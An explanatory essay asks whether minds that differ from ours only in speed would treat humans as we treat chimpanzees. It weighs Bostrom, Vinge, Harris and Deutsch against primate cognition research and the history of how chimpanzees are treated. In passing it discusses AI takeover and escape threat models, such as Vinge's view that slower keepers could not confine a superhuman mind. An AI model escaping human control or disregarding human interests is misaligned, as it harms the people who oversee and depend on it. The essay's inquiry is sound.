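# Would minds that differ from ours only in speed treat us as we treat chimpanzees?

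## The argument and what it assumes

A speed superintelligence is a mind that can do what a human mind does, but much faster. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014). His simplest example is an emulation, a working software copy of a particular human brain, running on a computer fast enough to outpace the original. The economist Robin Hanson shortened "emulation" to "em", and the short form is still used.

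According to one argument, minds that differ from ours only in speed would make ordinary people unimportant. Humans outthink chimpanzees, and chimpanzees have almost no say in what happens to them. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than ours would have a similar lead over us, so by this reasoning we would end up in the chimpanzees' position. The simplest version of the question is whether a mind exactly like yours, with your memories, tastes and friends, but running a thousand times faster, would come to treat you as people treat chimpanzees.

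The American writer Sam Harris brought the first half of this argument to a large audience. In a 2016 talk, transcribed by Digitalcast, he imagined a machine no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, he said, so in one week the machine would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work. He thought such machines would exceed us in ways we can't imagine, and that this was "true by virtue of speed alone". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, wrote up the talk that October, including his comparison with the way people treat ants. In a later video, Harris imagined ten very smart people thinking a billion times faster than we do. They would get through about 32 years of thinking each time you paused for a second, and he wondered what a conversation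 with them could be like.

### Speed, quality and numbers

Speed is only one of the three forms of superintelligence Bostrom distinguished. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on the subject, illustrates the different ways of getting better at something with a baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones.

A collective superintelligence is many smaller intellects working together. It does best on jobs that can be split into parts, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence, whatever its speed, can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice. Bostrom explained quality by pointing to the difference between humans and other animals. So the animal comparison began as an illustration of better minds, and it serves a different purpose in the argument about fast minds.

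Speed and numbers are more alike. When searching for one fact on the internet, a person working ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people finish only a little sooner than one. Group members also lose time talking to each other. The guide therefore suggests that a fast mind could do at least as well as a comparable group at anything the group can do. A possible exception is a group whose members know different things and approach problems differently, though a single fast mind could try varied approaches one after another.

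Each form suits different tasks, which Bostrom called its direct reach. He also held that each could in time produce the other two, so that their indirect reach is the same. A fast mind might, for example, spend its extra centuries designing a mind of better quality. If that happened, ordinary people would soon be dealing with something more than a quick human, and their prospects would depend on what that new mind was like. The argument about speed needs a narrower test, in which the fast mind stays human in kind. (The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had a name for this narrower possibility, "weak superhumanity".)

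Some readers doubt that speed and quality are really distinct. In the discussion below the guide, one observed that a human with enough patience can work through any computation by hand. On that view, a quality superintelligence is just a very fast one. Another replied that following a procedure is different from working out which one to follow, and that most people who could do the first might never manage the second.

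### What a speedup does to time

The speedup factor, k, is the number of times faster than an ordinary human a mind thinks. Clock time is time by the wall clock. Subjective time is the amount of thinking and experience that fits into it, and the relation between them is simple:

subjective time = k × clock time

| Clock time | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 11.6 days |
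| A sentence that takes ten seconds to say | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 116 days |
| An eight-hour day | 3.3 days | 333 days | 913 years |
| One year | 10 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |

The days in the table are twenty-four hours long. Between nine and five, a mind at k = 1,000 (the middle column) can fit in a thousand eight-hour working days, or about four years in an ordinary job.

Speed is always relative to something. Sandberg (2018) points out in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that nothing would change if everything sped up equally. A large k matters because the rest of the world doesn't speed up too, so to the fast mind it seems to have nearly stopped.

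Bostrom asked his readers to imagine thinking at 10,000 times normal speed while a friend drops a teacup. The cup drifts towards the carpet "over the course of several hours", and the friend's body gradually takes on the posture of someone who has just made a mistake. Meanwhile, you order a new cup, read a couple of scientific papers and have a nap. Milan reproduces the passage in *On the potential of superfast minds*.

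Three hours is a little long for the fall. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which is 75 minutes at k = 10,000. For the fall to last three hours, your friend would have to drop it from nearly six metres up. You could order a new cup before the old one hit the floor, but next-day delivery would take 27 subjective years. Delivery is a bottleneck, a step that limits the speed of the whole process because it doesn't get faster when thinking does.

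A fast mind would have to wait for replies from distant fast minds as well as from humans. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an online essay, works this out for k = 1,000,000. Light would cover only 300 metres in each subjective second, about as far as a jetliner flies in an ordinary second. Two such minds could chat if they shared a building, but a request to a distant website would take a subjective day or two.

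The argument that k could be large starts with hardware. By Bostrom's figures, electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons and can signal to each other about two million times faster. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows a thousand transistor operations for every neural spike and still gets a speed advantage of 10,000 times. Whether clock speeds indicate how fast an AI thinks is a separate dispute, taken up in the essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*.

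### The four premises

Written out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. A human-like mind could run at a large k.
2. Its advantage over us would then be as great as ours over chimpanzees.
3. That kind of advantage explains how we treat chimpanzees.
4. The fast mind would therefore treat us likewise.

The conclusion is that slower humans would become irrelevant.

Premise 1 is a claim about engineering. Hanson assumes it in his imagined economy of ems (emulated brains) and works out how people running at different speeds might live and trade. We can check this against real machines such as share-trading programs and AI agents, which already act faster than their owners, although they are not copies of anyone's brain.

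Premise 2 is less clear, because "advantage" can mean two things. It can mean understanding more, as a human understands a contract and a chimpanzee does not, or it can mean getting more done, and so winning when interests conflict. If Anyone Builds It offers evidence that the second kind matters. Groups of humans have repeatedly dominated other groups through fairly small leads in science, technology and planning, and it gives the Spanish conquistadors as an example. The two sides in those conquests did not differ much in brain size or architecture.

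The Spanish conquest of Mexico supports premise 2 less than it seems to. It is good evidence that a modest lead can bring a great deal of power, but it isn't an example of a gap like the one between species. The Spaniards and the peoples of Mexico learned each other's languages, bargained and formed alliances, and nobody does that with chimpanzees. The conquest is still not reassuring, because a winning side can behave terribly towards people it understands perfectly well.

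Two thought experiments separate these meanings. In the first, a dog's mind runs a thousand times faster, which tests whether speed can replace understanding. In the second, a viewer watches a slow-motion video of a station platform and has time to study each person while they barely move, which tests how much power comes from having more time to think. The trading programs are also relevant to power, because they show how much a speed advantage helps when other people and institutions can respond to it.

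Premise 3 is about the chimpanzees. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book, attributes humanity's dominant position to the ingenuity of our brains, not to any special strength of muscle or teeth. The book's description on its Oxford Martin School page (2014) adds that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that our fate would depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence.

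Both remarks are about who holds power, which doesn't determine how the powerful behave. Humans have hunted gorillas, put them in zoos and set up national parks to protect them, while their mental advantage over gorillas stayed much the same. A small child's fate also depends more on its parents than on the child. To explain how people treat chimpanzees, a difference in minds has to account for how people use their power as well as why they have it. The record of real chimpanzees is evidence of both what separates them from us and what people have done with them.

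### Three ways to be irrelevant

The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "irrelevant" can mean three things. A person is economically irrelevant when nobody needs their work, politically irrelevant when their decisions do not affect outcomes, and morally irrelevant when nobody takes their interests into account.

Being useful, having a say in decisions and having one's interests count often occur separately. A baby does no useful work and makes no decisions, yet a household may arrange its whole life around the baby's interests. Slave owners needed the work of enslaved people while denying them any say and discounting their suffering. A retired voter may do no work for anyone and still help vote out a government. So even if fast minds would not need our work, it doesn't follow that they would ignore our votes, much less that they would not care if we were hurt.

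Speed bears most directly on political irrelevance. Sandberg discusses Bostrom's idea of a fast take-off, a very rapid rise in the power of AI, in which "events move too quickly for human decisions to matter". Humans in that situation would be irrelevant because they act too late, even if nobody despises them or has formed an opinion of them. At intermediate speeds there may be no time for careful deliberation, but Sandberg thinks people could still carry out plans they had prepared in advance. Whether people can act in time depends on what has to be decided and on who can start, stop or delay the process.

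Whether slow minds would be economically irrelevant to fast ones depends on what the fast minds would have to do for themselves without the slow ones' help. A mind that can do a working year's thinking in a morning may have little use for slow thinkers, but it might still want manual labour, materials, land or permission from them. People do not trade with ants, but how far that example applies here depends on whether the reason is that ants are slow or small, or that nobody can make an agreement with them.

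The argument relies most on premise 4 for its claim that we would be morally irrelevant. The first three premises, if true, show only that a fast mind *could* treat us as we treat chimpanzees. Showing that it *would* requires a further assumption about what the fast mind wants and how it sees its connection to us. Slow people might bore it, we might be in the way of things it wanted, or its old promises and affections might wear out over the long subjective years. All of these are possible, but none is part of the definition of a speed superintelligence.

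Here too, Harris's argument depends on the minds' goals as well as their speed. He worries that we might build minds that "no longer care what we want", though he makes an exception for minds built with a deep concern to serve human wishes. Great speed would make bad goals more dangerous, but we could not infer a mind's goals from its speed.

Sandberg gives a reason why speed might nonetheless damage the connection itself. People in a relationship or a shared society must be able to respond to each other meaningfully, and the slowest participant sets the pace. Fast systems would therefore have an incentive to deal mostly with each other and limit their contact with humans. This is the most serious support that speed gives premise 4, because it requires no ill will on either side and would apply even to an em that began with every intention of keeping in touch.

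It is unclear how strong the incentive would be. People do keep up friendships by letter, and a mind in software may also be able to slow itself down, which letter writers cannot do. One reader of *Subjective Relativity* noted that an electronic mind need not run at full speed all the time and could slow down to make a long space voyage bearable. Presumably it could do the same for a dinner with its parents, but it would fall behind everyone who stayed fast. In the case of a fast person with slow friends, the person facing this choice starts out loving the people who have become so slow.

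## Humans and chimpanzees: what separates them, and how people treat them

According to Premise 3, our mental advantage explains how we treat chimpanzees, so it matters what that advantage is. If chimpanzees were just slow humans, they would solve the problems we can, given enough time, and a very fast mind might well be to us what we are to chimpanzees. Psychologists have given chimpanzees and human children the same problems, sometimes allowing the chimpanzees far more time, and the results mostly go against the idea that chimpanzees are just slow humans.

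### Apes and two-year-olds

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year and were years away from school. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Ten tasks dealt with the physical world and included tracking a reward while its hiding place moved and fetching something with a stick. The other six were social and included copying a solution and working out what somebody was trying and failing to do.

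The researchers wanted to choose between two explanations of human cleverness. The general intelligence hypothesis is that bigger brains do everything better. They remember more, learn faster and perceive faster, so children should beat apes at nearly everything. The cultural intelligence hypothesis, which the researchers favoured, is that humans evolved particular skills for learning from one another and pick up most of their other skills by growing up among people who already have them. If so, small children should be ahead only on the social tasks.

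| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The idea that humans differ from chimpanzees only in speed is a version of the general intelligence hypothesis, which fit the results poorly. Chimpanzees did three times as well as two-year-old children with the stick, while the children did more than eight times as well at copying a demonstration. If the children were just faster chimpanzees, they should have done better at both.

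Children also did better on three physical tasks in which they had to work out a cause before acting, like the one with the noise. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the human speciality may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. It is also somewhat unclear how much the tests can detect. When Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave them to 18 macaques and baboons in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, the monkeys' results were largely comparable to the apes'. Finally, the children matched chimpanzees in understanding the physical world at two and a half, before they had absorbed most of what people teach children, but adult humans understand it better than chimpanzees do.

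### A chimpanzee with a quick memory

A chimpanzee has looked faster than people on at least one task. In 2007 the primatologists Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa described a young chimpanzee called Ayumu, who had learned to touch numerals on a screen in order. Five numerals appeared for 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. Ayumu then touched the squares in the right order about 79% of the time, and none of the nine humans who tried the task came close to that accuracy.

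The humans, though, had not had Ayumu's extensive practice. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, found that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practising. Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, then turned the task into an online game, which about 170 people played. On five numerals, 66 of them averaged within 5% of Ayumu's score, but the game was easier than Ayumu's task because it always used consecutive numerals starting from 1.

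People did worse on longer sequences. The best player on nine numerals got 18% of trials right, while chimpanzees reportedly got 80% right with eight. Roberts and Quillinan concluded that Ayumu was still ahead. Collins reviews later criticism in a blog post, *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, and concludes that the claim that chimpanzees have superior memory doesn't hold up.

Whichever side of the argument about speed is right, it is hard to call Ayumu slow, because he took in five numerals in about the time a human eye needs to move once. Roberts and Quillinan also cite eye-tracking research in which chimpanzees looked at more points per second than humans did.

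### Twelve times as long

A better test of the "slow human" idea would give chimpanzees extra time. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) did this more or less by accident in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*. They were studying how people improve on what they learned from others and pass on the improved version, a process called cumulative culture. They built a puzzle box with three stages, each depending on the one before. Pushing a door aside released a piece of carrot, pressing a button let the door slide further to reach some apple, and turning a dial gave access to grapes. Children aged three and four got stickers instead, with the best ones at the last stage.

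Four groups of chimpanzees, 33 animals in all, had the box for 30 hours per group. One chimpanzee reached the last stage and four others reached the second. Eight groups of children, 35 in all, had two and a half hours per group, and 15 of them reached the last stage. The chimpanzees had twelve times as long, so if they differed from small children only in thinking at a twelfth of the speed, the two species should have done about equally well. This is only a rough test, since the animals shared a box and may have spent much of the time doing something else. In each of four more groups, the researchers trained one female to work all three stages in front of the others, but this didn't help much.

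The children worked on the box together. They told each other which button to push, copied what they saw, and 215 times gave away stickers they had won. The researchers saw no chimpanzee volunteer food, and chimpanzee mothers took food from their young more often than the young took it from them. All 15 children who reached the last stage had some kind of social support. Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity explained the difference between the children and the chimpanzees.

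Other researchers have questioned that explanation. The stickers may have been easy to give away, and National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't* included the question of whether children working for candy would have been as easy-going. In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for 20 minutes each, and found that children could reach the last stage with nobody to copy.

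So social support helps, but a child doesn't need it to open this box. That makes the gap between the species harder to explain by teamwork alone, because a lone child could do in 20 minutes what 32 of 33 chimpanzees had not done in 30 hours. Individual ability must account for some of the gap, although a nursery child has already come across many buttons and dials.

### Skills that chimpanzees don't invent

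Chimpanzees learn from each other, and recent work has made the difference between them and humans look less absolute. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) installed a kind of vending machine for each of two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, at the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open while putting the ball in a hole, and push the drawer back.

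The machines stood in the enclosures for three months with about 75 balls lying around each. The chimpanzees were keen to get the peanuts stored inside, and each group once broke the lid off and ate them. But no chimpanzee worked the drawer, and the caretakers found no balls in the machines during a further eight months of looser checks.

The researchers then trained one female from each group, about 20 minutes a day for eight days, while the others watched. Within two months, 14 more chimpanzees had learned the skill. Rachel first succeeded after seeing it done nine times and went on to do it 926 times, while Renate watched it 406 times and never succeeded.

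No chimpanzee invented the skill in eleven months of opportunity, but some learned it within weeks once they could watch others do it. It is still unclear exactly what they copied. Some researchers argue that apes never copy know-how, and that seeing others at work draws an ape's attention to a place or an object, after which it reinvents a behaviour that was already within its reach. Van Leeuwen and colleagues think that explanation fits badly with a skill nobody invented in all that time, but they say further experiments are needed to rule out simpler kinds of learning.

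Evidence from the wild supports this. Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues (2024), in *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, compared chimpanzees' genes with their foraging habits at 35 sites across Africa, according to the University of Zurich's *"Genetic Time Machine" Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures*. The strongest links between populations that are now far apart involved techniques that need several tools in sequence. In the Congo region, chimpanzees dig a tunnel to a termite nest with a stout stick, then fish in it with a plant stem they have chewed into a brush. If such techniques are rarely invented, they most likely spread with females, who move to new groups when young. The researchers call this cumulative culture at an early stage.

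Chimpanzee culture has been at an early stage for a long time. Chimpanzees have been cracking nuts with stone hammers for more than 4,000 years, according to archaeological work described in *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (2025). Humans already had writing 4,000 years ago, and have since gone from bronze to microchips. Gunasekaram and colleagues suggest that our ancestors began to move between groups more often, and so came to depend on exchanging knowledge.

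### Where human power came from

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses this difference to explain human success in general. *The Secret of Our Success* argues that our power comes more from knowledge accumulated over many generations than from anyone's ability to solve problems alone. A reader summarises the book in a comment on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online essay about whether the chimpanzee comparison tells us anything about AI. European explorers often died in places where local people lived well, because they lacked the locals' knowledge. Small societies that lost contact with others sometimes forgot how to make complicated things such as boats. The reader adds that a physics degree would be little help to someone who had to make bronze.

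The dates fit this account. Our species is at least about 200,000 years old and farming is about 12,000 years old, so people lived without farming for at least 94% of that time. The writer David Chapman, whom another commenter quotes, points out that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He is almost certain that better brains played no part in the rise in human power since the industrial revolution.

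The contrary view is that better brains came first and allowed knowledge to accumulate. Human brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. One of the same commenters argues that even early members of our species probably depended on cooking and grinding their food in ways they had to learn from others, so they were already unusually good learners. A modest gain in individual intelligence might have been enough to start this accumulation. Once it started, better learners had an advantage, and evolution could favour still better learning.

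These views are easier to combine than their supporters sometimes suggest. Chapman's point shows that a human brain doesn't bring much power by itself, and the child alone with the puzzle box suggests that there is something special about the brain all the same. Neither view makes chimpanzees into slow humans. Their lives are long enough to learn a great deal, and a chimpanzee with ten thousand years to spare would still lack most of what lets a child learn from a sentence. (Whether speeding up an animal's mind could make up for this is the question in the case of the sped-up dog.)

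However, Henrich's account partly supports the argument about speed. If accumulated knowledge made humans powerful, a population of fast minds could accumulate it much faster than we do. One commenter on the essay imagined waking for one day a month while everyone else lived as usual, which is roughly what it would be like to live among people at k = 30. The commenter expected to be overwhelmed within a few subjective days. But someone in that position could still ask what had happened and understand much of the answer, which a chimpanzee can't do.

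### The trouble with a single example

The chimpanzee comparison also draws on just one pair of species. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* considers whether smarter animals generally dominate less smart ones, but identifies no such pattern. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the lions and leopards they share parts of Africa with, yet these cats sometimes kill them.

Ravens and dogs also do well on cognitive tests without having much power over other species. Ravens do about as well as great apes on a range of physical and social tests, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks, Herrmann and colleagues note, but people still control where most dogs can go.

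The usual reply is that intelligence has a threshold. Below it, being cleverer is one useful trait among many, like sharp teeth. A species that crosses it can make weapons, store food and build on what earlier generations knew, and other animals can't compete. The essay's author finds this plausible for humans and chimpanzees, but considers it an open question whether a similar threshold separates us from some future mind.

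A reader commenting on *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) suggested a version of the threshold idea, in which general intelligence is of little use until it gets close to the human level. Grace replied that animals should then have either a lot of it or none, as with flying, whereas they seem to be spread along a range. Her objection is strong against a threshold for being useful at all, but weaker against a threshold for accumulating knowledge, because intelligence could be very useful to a raven without enabling ravens to accumulate knowledge.

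A human mind running at k = 1,000 has language and learns from others, but so do we. To repeat the human–chimpanzee relationship, the fast mind would have to cross a further threshold that we can't, and one example of a threshold is not much evidence that there is a second.

### What people do with chimpanzees

Chimpanzees are still in our power. Probably no more than a few hundred thousand remain in the wild, so there are tens of thousands of people for every wild one. The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists the species as endangered and the western subspecies as critically endangered. Researchers estimate that the number of western chimpanzees fell by about 80% between 1990 and 2014.

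Much of this harm is a side effect. People clear forest for farms and mines, and cut roads through it to get timber out. A farmer can plant oil palms where chimpanzees used to nest without having any opinion of chimpanzees. Even people who are fond of wild apes can harm them, because tourists and researchers who come to see them can give them fatal respiratory infections.

People also treat other people this way, which is a problem for premise 3. Besides the conquest of Mexico, companies and governments have driven forest communities off their land for plantations and dams. Somebody powerful wanted the land and the inhabitants couldn't stop them, and a mental gap is only one way that can happen.

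Hunting is one way people use chimpanzees. Hunters kill them for meat, and traders sell the infants as pets, usually after somebody has shot the mother. Many African sanctuaries exist because of this trade. The chimpanzees in Herrmann and colleagues' tests lived in two of them, Ngamba Island in Uganda and Tchimpounga in the Republic of Congo, so a good part of what we know about chimpanzees' minds comes from animals that people had orphaned.

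Laboratories used chimpanzees because they are so similar to us. The United States sent a chimpanzee called Ham into space in 1961 to test whether a person could work there, and American researchers later infected chimpanzees with hepatitis viruses and HIV. Researchers who believed chimpanzees were very different from humans would have had no reason to use them. The experiments depended on chimpanzees having bodies like ours and on a moral rule that didn't protect them.

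In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine found most biomedical research on chimpanzees unnecessary. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of it, announced in 2013 that it would retire most of its chimpanzees. In 2015 the US Fish and Wildlife Service gave captive chimpanzees the same endangered status as wild ones, and the NIH decided to retire the 50 it had kept in reserve. Invasive research on chimpanzees in the United States has effectively ended, and some now live in a sanctuary in Louisiana, built a generation after researchers were infecting chimpanzees. As with gorillas, people changed how they treated chimpanzees even though the mental gap stayed the same.

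People's indifference to chimpanzees often becomes apparent when the chimpanzees are no longer useful. The New York Blood Center had used chimpanzees in Liberia for hepatitis research and then moved them to river islands, where they depended on people for food and fresh water. In 2015 it stopped paying for the care of more than sixty of them. They had become economically irrelevant, in the sense introduced earlier, and the Blood Center acted as if they were morally irrelevant too. Local caretakers kept feeding them, an American animal charity raised money, and in 2017 the Blood Center agreed to contribute six million dollars.

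People who care about chimpanzees have recently begun to value their cultures as well as their survival. *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures* (2025) describes the view that an animal culture is worth protecting for its own sake as well as for how it helps the animals. On that view, losing a community that fishes for termites in its own way matters even if there are plenty of chimpanzees elsewhere. Still, such care reaches a small share of chimpanzees, and what happens to the forest affects most wild ones more than how people feel about them.

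Some lawyers have tried to win legal rights for chimpanzees. The Nonhuman Rights Project asked New York courts to free a captive chimpanzee called Tommy through habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention. An appeals court refused in 2014, reasoning that chimpanzees can't take on legal duties. When the state's highest court declined to hear the case in 2018, one of its judges, Eugene Fahey, agreed with the outcome but wrote that a chimpanzee is certainly not just a thing. A judge in Argentina had gone further in 2016 and ordered a zoo to send a chimpanzee called Cecilia to a sanctuary in Brazil. In 2025 the Michigan Court of Appeals rejected a similar request for seven chimpanzees in a zoo.

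The 2014 decision shows how a mental difference can affect treatment through a rule that people chose. The rule is debatable, because babies can't take on legal duties either, yet the law counts them as persons. It would also be odd to use it against slow humans, who can sign a lease and go to court over it, even if signing takes what feels like a year to a faster mind.

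## The sped-up dog: can speed replace a better mind?

If speed could make up for a less capable mind, a dog that thought fast enough would eventually understand what people understand. Imagining such a dog can test premise 2, which treats the gap between fast and slow humans as equal to the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The example comes from Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), in which he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He brought up fast thinking while arguing that keepers who thought more slowly could not confine such an intelligence.

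He called a mind that only thinks faster than ours "weakly superhuman" and said strong superhumanity would take more than speed. To show the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He clearly expected the answer to be no.

At k = 1,000, those thousand years would take one year of clock time. A border collie called Chaser learned the names of 1,022 toys in about three years of training. At that rate she would know about 340,000 names after a thousand years, if her memory could hold them and she could keep learning from a trainer who seemed to her almost motionless. Most people know far fewer words than that, but she would only have a longer list of names, and it is hard to see why the extra centuries would lead her to wonder what a name is.

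Vinge allowed that the result might be different if somebody "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind before speeding it up. Speed would then multiply the new abilities along with the old ones. But the new abilities would come from the rewiring, which somebody other than the dog would have to do.

### What Vinge expected from speed

Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that people could better predict the future by thinking about the strong kind. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts much faster than speech or writing allows, and perhaps to copy and merge parts of themselves.

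He also doubted that the weak kind would last. He thought a mind running a million times faster than ours would probably "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". Three weeks at that speed is about 57,000 subjective years. Elsewhere in the essay, he guessed that a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years.

Vinge wrote that a machine that far surpassed every human intellectually would not be our tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Like Bostrom in his animal comparisons, he was describing a better mind there rather than a faster one.

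One passage in Vinge's essay seems to support using the comparison for fast minds, because it makes the gap between humans and other animals look like a gap in speed. Vinge wrote that animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can imagine what an action would lead to, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would take us into a future as different from our past as we are from the lower animals.

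But humans got that lead through a new method, not by running natural selection faster. They could imagine a bad idea failing instead of dying of it. Chaser at k = 1,000 would still use her old methods. A better method often saves time too, so we can't tell from a large difference in how long two minds take whether one of them merely runs faster.

### A fast dog and a fast chess computer

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, used the dog against the idea of a technological singularity, by which he meant machines redesigning themselves until their intelligence runs away from ours. Silicon is much faster than brain tissue, he agreed, but a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on many years of experience and training, and Walsh doubted that a higher clock speed could replace them. (He did expect machines to exceed human intelligence eventually.)

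The sped-up dog is a good argument that speed alone doesn't make a mind cleverer, but it applies less well to a sped-up human, who can already play chess, read about it and design a better computer to play it on. A fast human would also finish years of training sooner, at least in subjects that people can learn from books.

Chess shows how much speed can do once somebody has found the method. In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining up to 200 million positions a second. A person working through the same program with a pencil, at one position a second, would need more than 1,100 years to choose a move that took Deep Blue three minutes. But engineers had spent years on the program, and without it the chips would have played no better than Walsh's dog.

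### Twenty poodles

In *Genius dogs*, posted to a mailing list that October, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain would become superintelligent if it were sped up enough, and whether a dog's would. He thought that even dogs could perform at the level of a genius. His half-serious recipe for such a dog relies on a Turing machine.

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a long tape divided into squares, each with room for one symbol, and it reads one square at a time. Its next step depends on the symbol it reads, its internal state and a fixed table of rules. It may write a new symbol, move one square left or right, and change its state.

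A person can add one to a binary number, written one digit to a square, by following two rules from the right-hand end. If the square holds a 1, they change it to 0 and move one square left. If it holds a 0 or is blank, they write 1 and stop. This turns 1011 into 1100, or eleven into twelve, and the person needn't know that they are adding.

A universal Turing machine can do the work of any other Turing machine if someone writes the other machine's rules on its tape. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, a universal machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Bostrom pointed out that a person of normal intelligence is such a machine, given enough scrap paper, time and patience. If a superintelligence is a computation, a person could in principle carry out that computation by hand.

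Bostrom imagined replacing the person with twenty poodles trained to do the basic steps. Each dog sees a coloured light and responds by pushing with a paw. He thought poodles could learn this in a few months. He then imagined copying their brains into software on a "Jupiter brain", a hypothetical computer the size of a planet. The computer shows the virtual dogs the tape through signals to their optic nerves and reads their responses from their motor nerves. The dogs don't have to remember the program, because the instructions are on one side of the tape and they can run back and forth between its parts.

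One dog would get bored and start making mistakes. Twenty dogs won't all get bored at the same moment, so the majority's answer counts as the output, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. If each dog independently pushes with the wrong paw once in a hundred steps, eleven or more will be wrong on the same step only about once in 65 quadrillion steps.

Finally, the dogs need a program to carry out. It could be what Bostrom called a universal intelligence algorithm, or it could simulate a human genius's brain moment by moment. When the dogs carry it out, the result is "amazing feats of genius".

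Estimates of the computing needed to simulate a brain vary widely, but suppose that one second of the genius's thought takes a quadrillion steps. At one step a second, the poodles would take about 32 million years to simulate that second. To keep up with a living genius, they would need a k of a quadrillion. At that speed, they would make a mistake about once a minute, even with the voting.

### Where the genius is

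Bostrom's post drew quick replies, most of which pointed to the program. The same day, Finney (1997) objected in *Re: Genius dogs* that Bostrom had assumed a superintelligent program. Anyone who had one could run it far better on an ordinary computer than on a pack of dogs, and the interesting question was how hard it would be to write. If anything was superintelligent, it was the mind that the dogs' work simulated, not the dogs themselves.

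Yudkowsky (1997), replying under the same title, wrote that it doesn't matter whether a human, a dog or a robot carries out the steps, because it is the program that is or isn't intelligent. Several replies alluded to the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language.

Sandberg (1997) distinguished between finding good solutions and solving many problems in a given time. Speeding up a mind helps only with the second, he wrote, so a dog copied into software would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia. The distinction is useful but a little too sharp, because extra time can also lead to better solutions. Deep Blue found good moves because it examined so many, and a person will usually write a better letter in a month than in a minute. More time improves the quality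 of work until a mind reaches the limit of what it can think of and recognise as good, and a dog reaches that limit early.

The next day, Bostrom (1997) agreed that only the whole system would be superintelligent, and that the message was "rather silly". He still thought the missing program might be simple. Someone who knew enough about conditions on the young Earth might get intelligence by simulating four billion years of evolution. A learning rule short enough to fit on the back of an envelope might also work, given a powerful enough computer. He suggested that nobody had found such a rule because it would be too inefficient to be of practical use.

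With unlimited computing power, speed matters more than the example of the sped-up poodle suggests, because crude methods work and a mind wouldn't need to be very clever to use them. Bostrom suggested that a person of normal intelligence who knew a little programming could learn in less than a week how to build a superintelligence on an arbitrarily powerful computer. But someone would still have to teach the method, and the student would have to understand it, which a person might manage but a poodle couldn't.

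Finney had also asked whether a person whose thinking sped up a million times, with no special program to run, would be superintelligent just by using their own powers of reasoning. Bostrom said yes, if the person had enough motivation and had already learned a universal intelligence algorithm. He set aside how little the person would see or hear, which he expected to drive them mad within a second, or 11.6 subjective days. This did not really answer Finney's question, which was about a person without such an algorithm.

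### Deutsch's case that there are no higher minds

The physicist David Deutsch has a more general argument against ranking minds above and below ours. In *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that any mind capable of explaining things can, in principle, explain whatever any other mind can. This claim is called universality, and it has one part about hardware and another about ideas.

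Deutsch's argument about hardware starts from the point Bostrom made with scrap paper, that brains can run any program. Their only limits are therefore speed and memory, and people can extend both. Deutsch said that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to make our own thinking just as fast.

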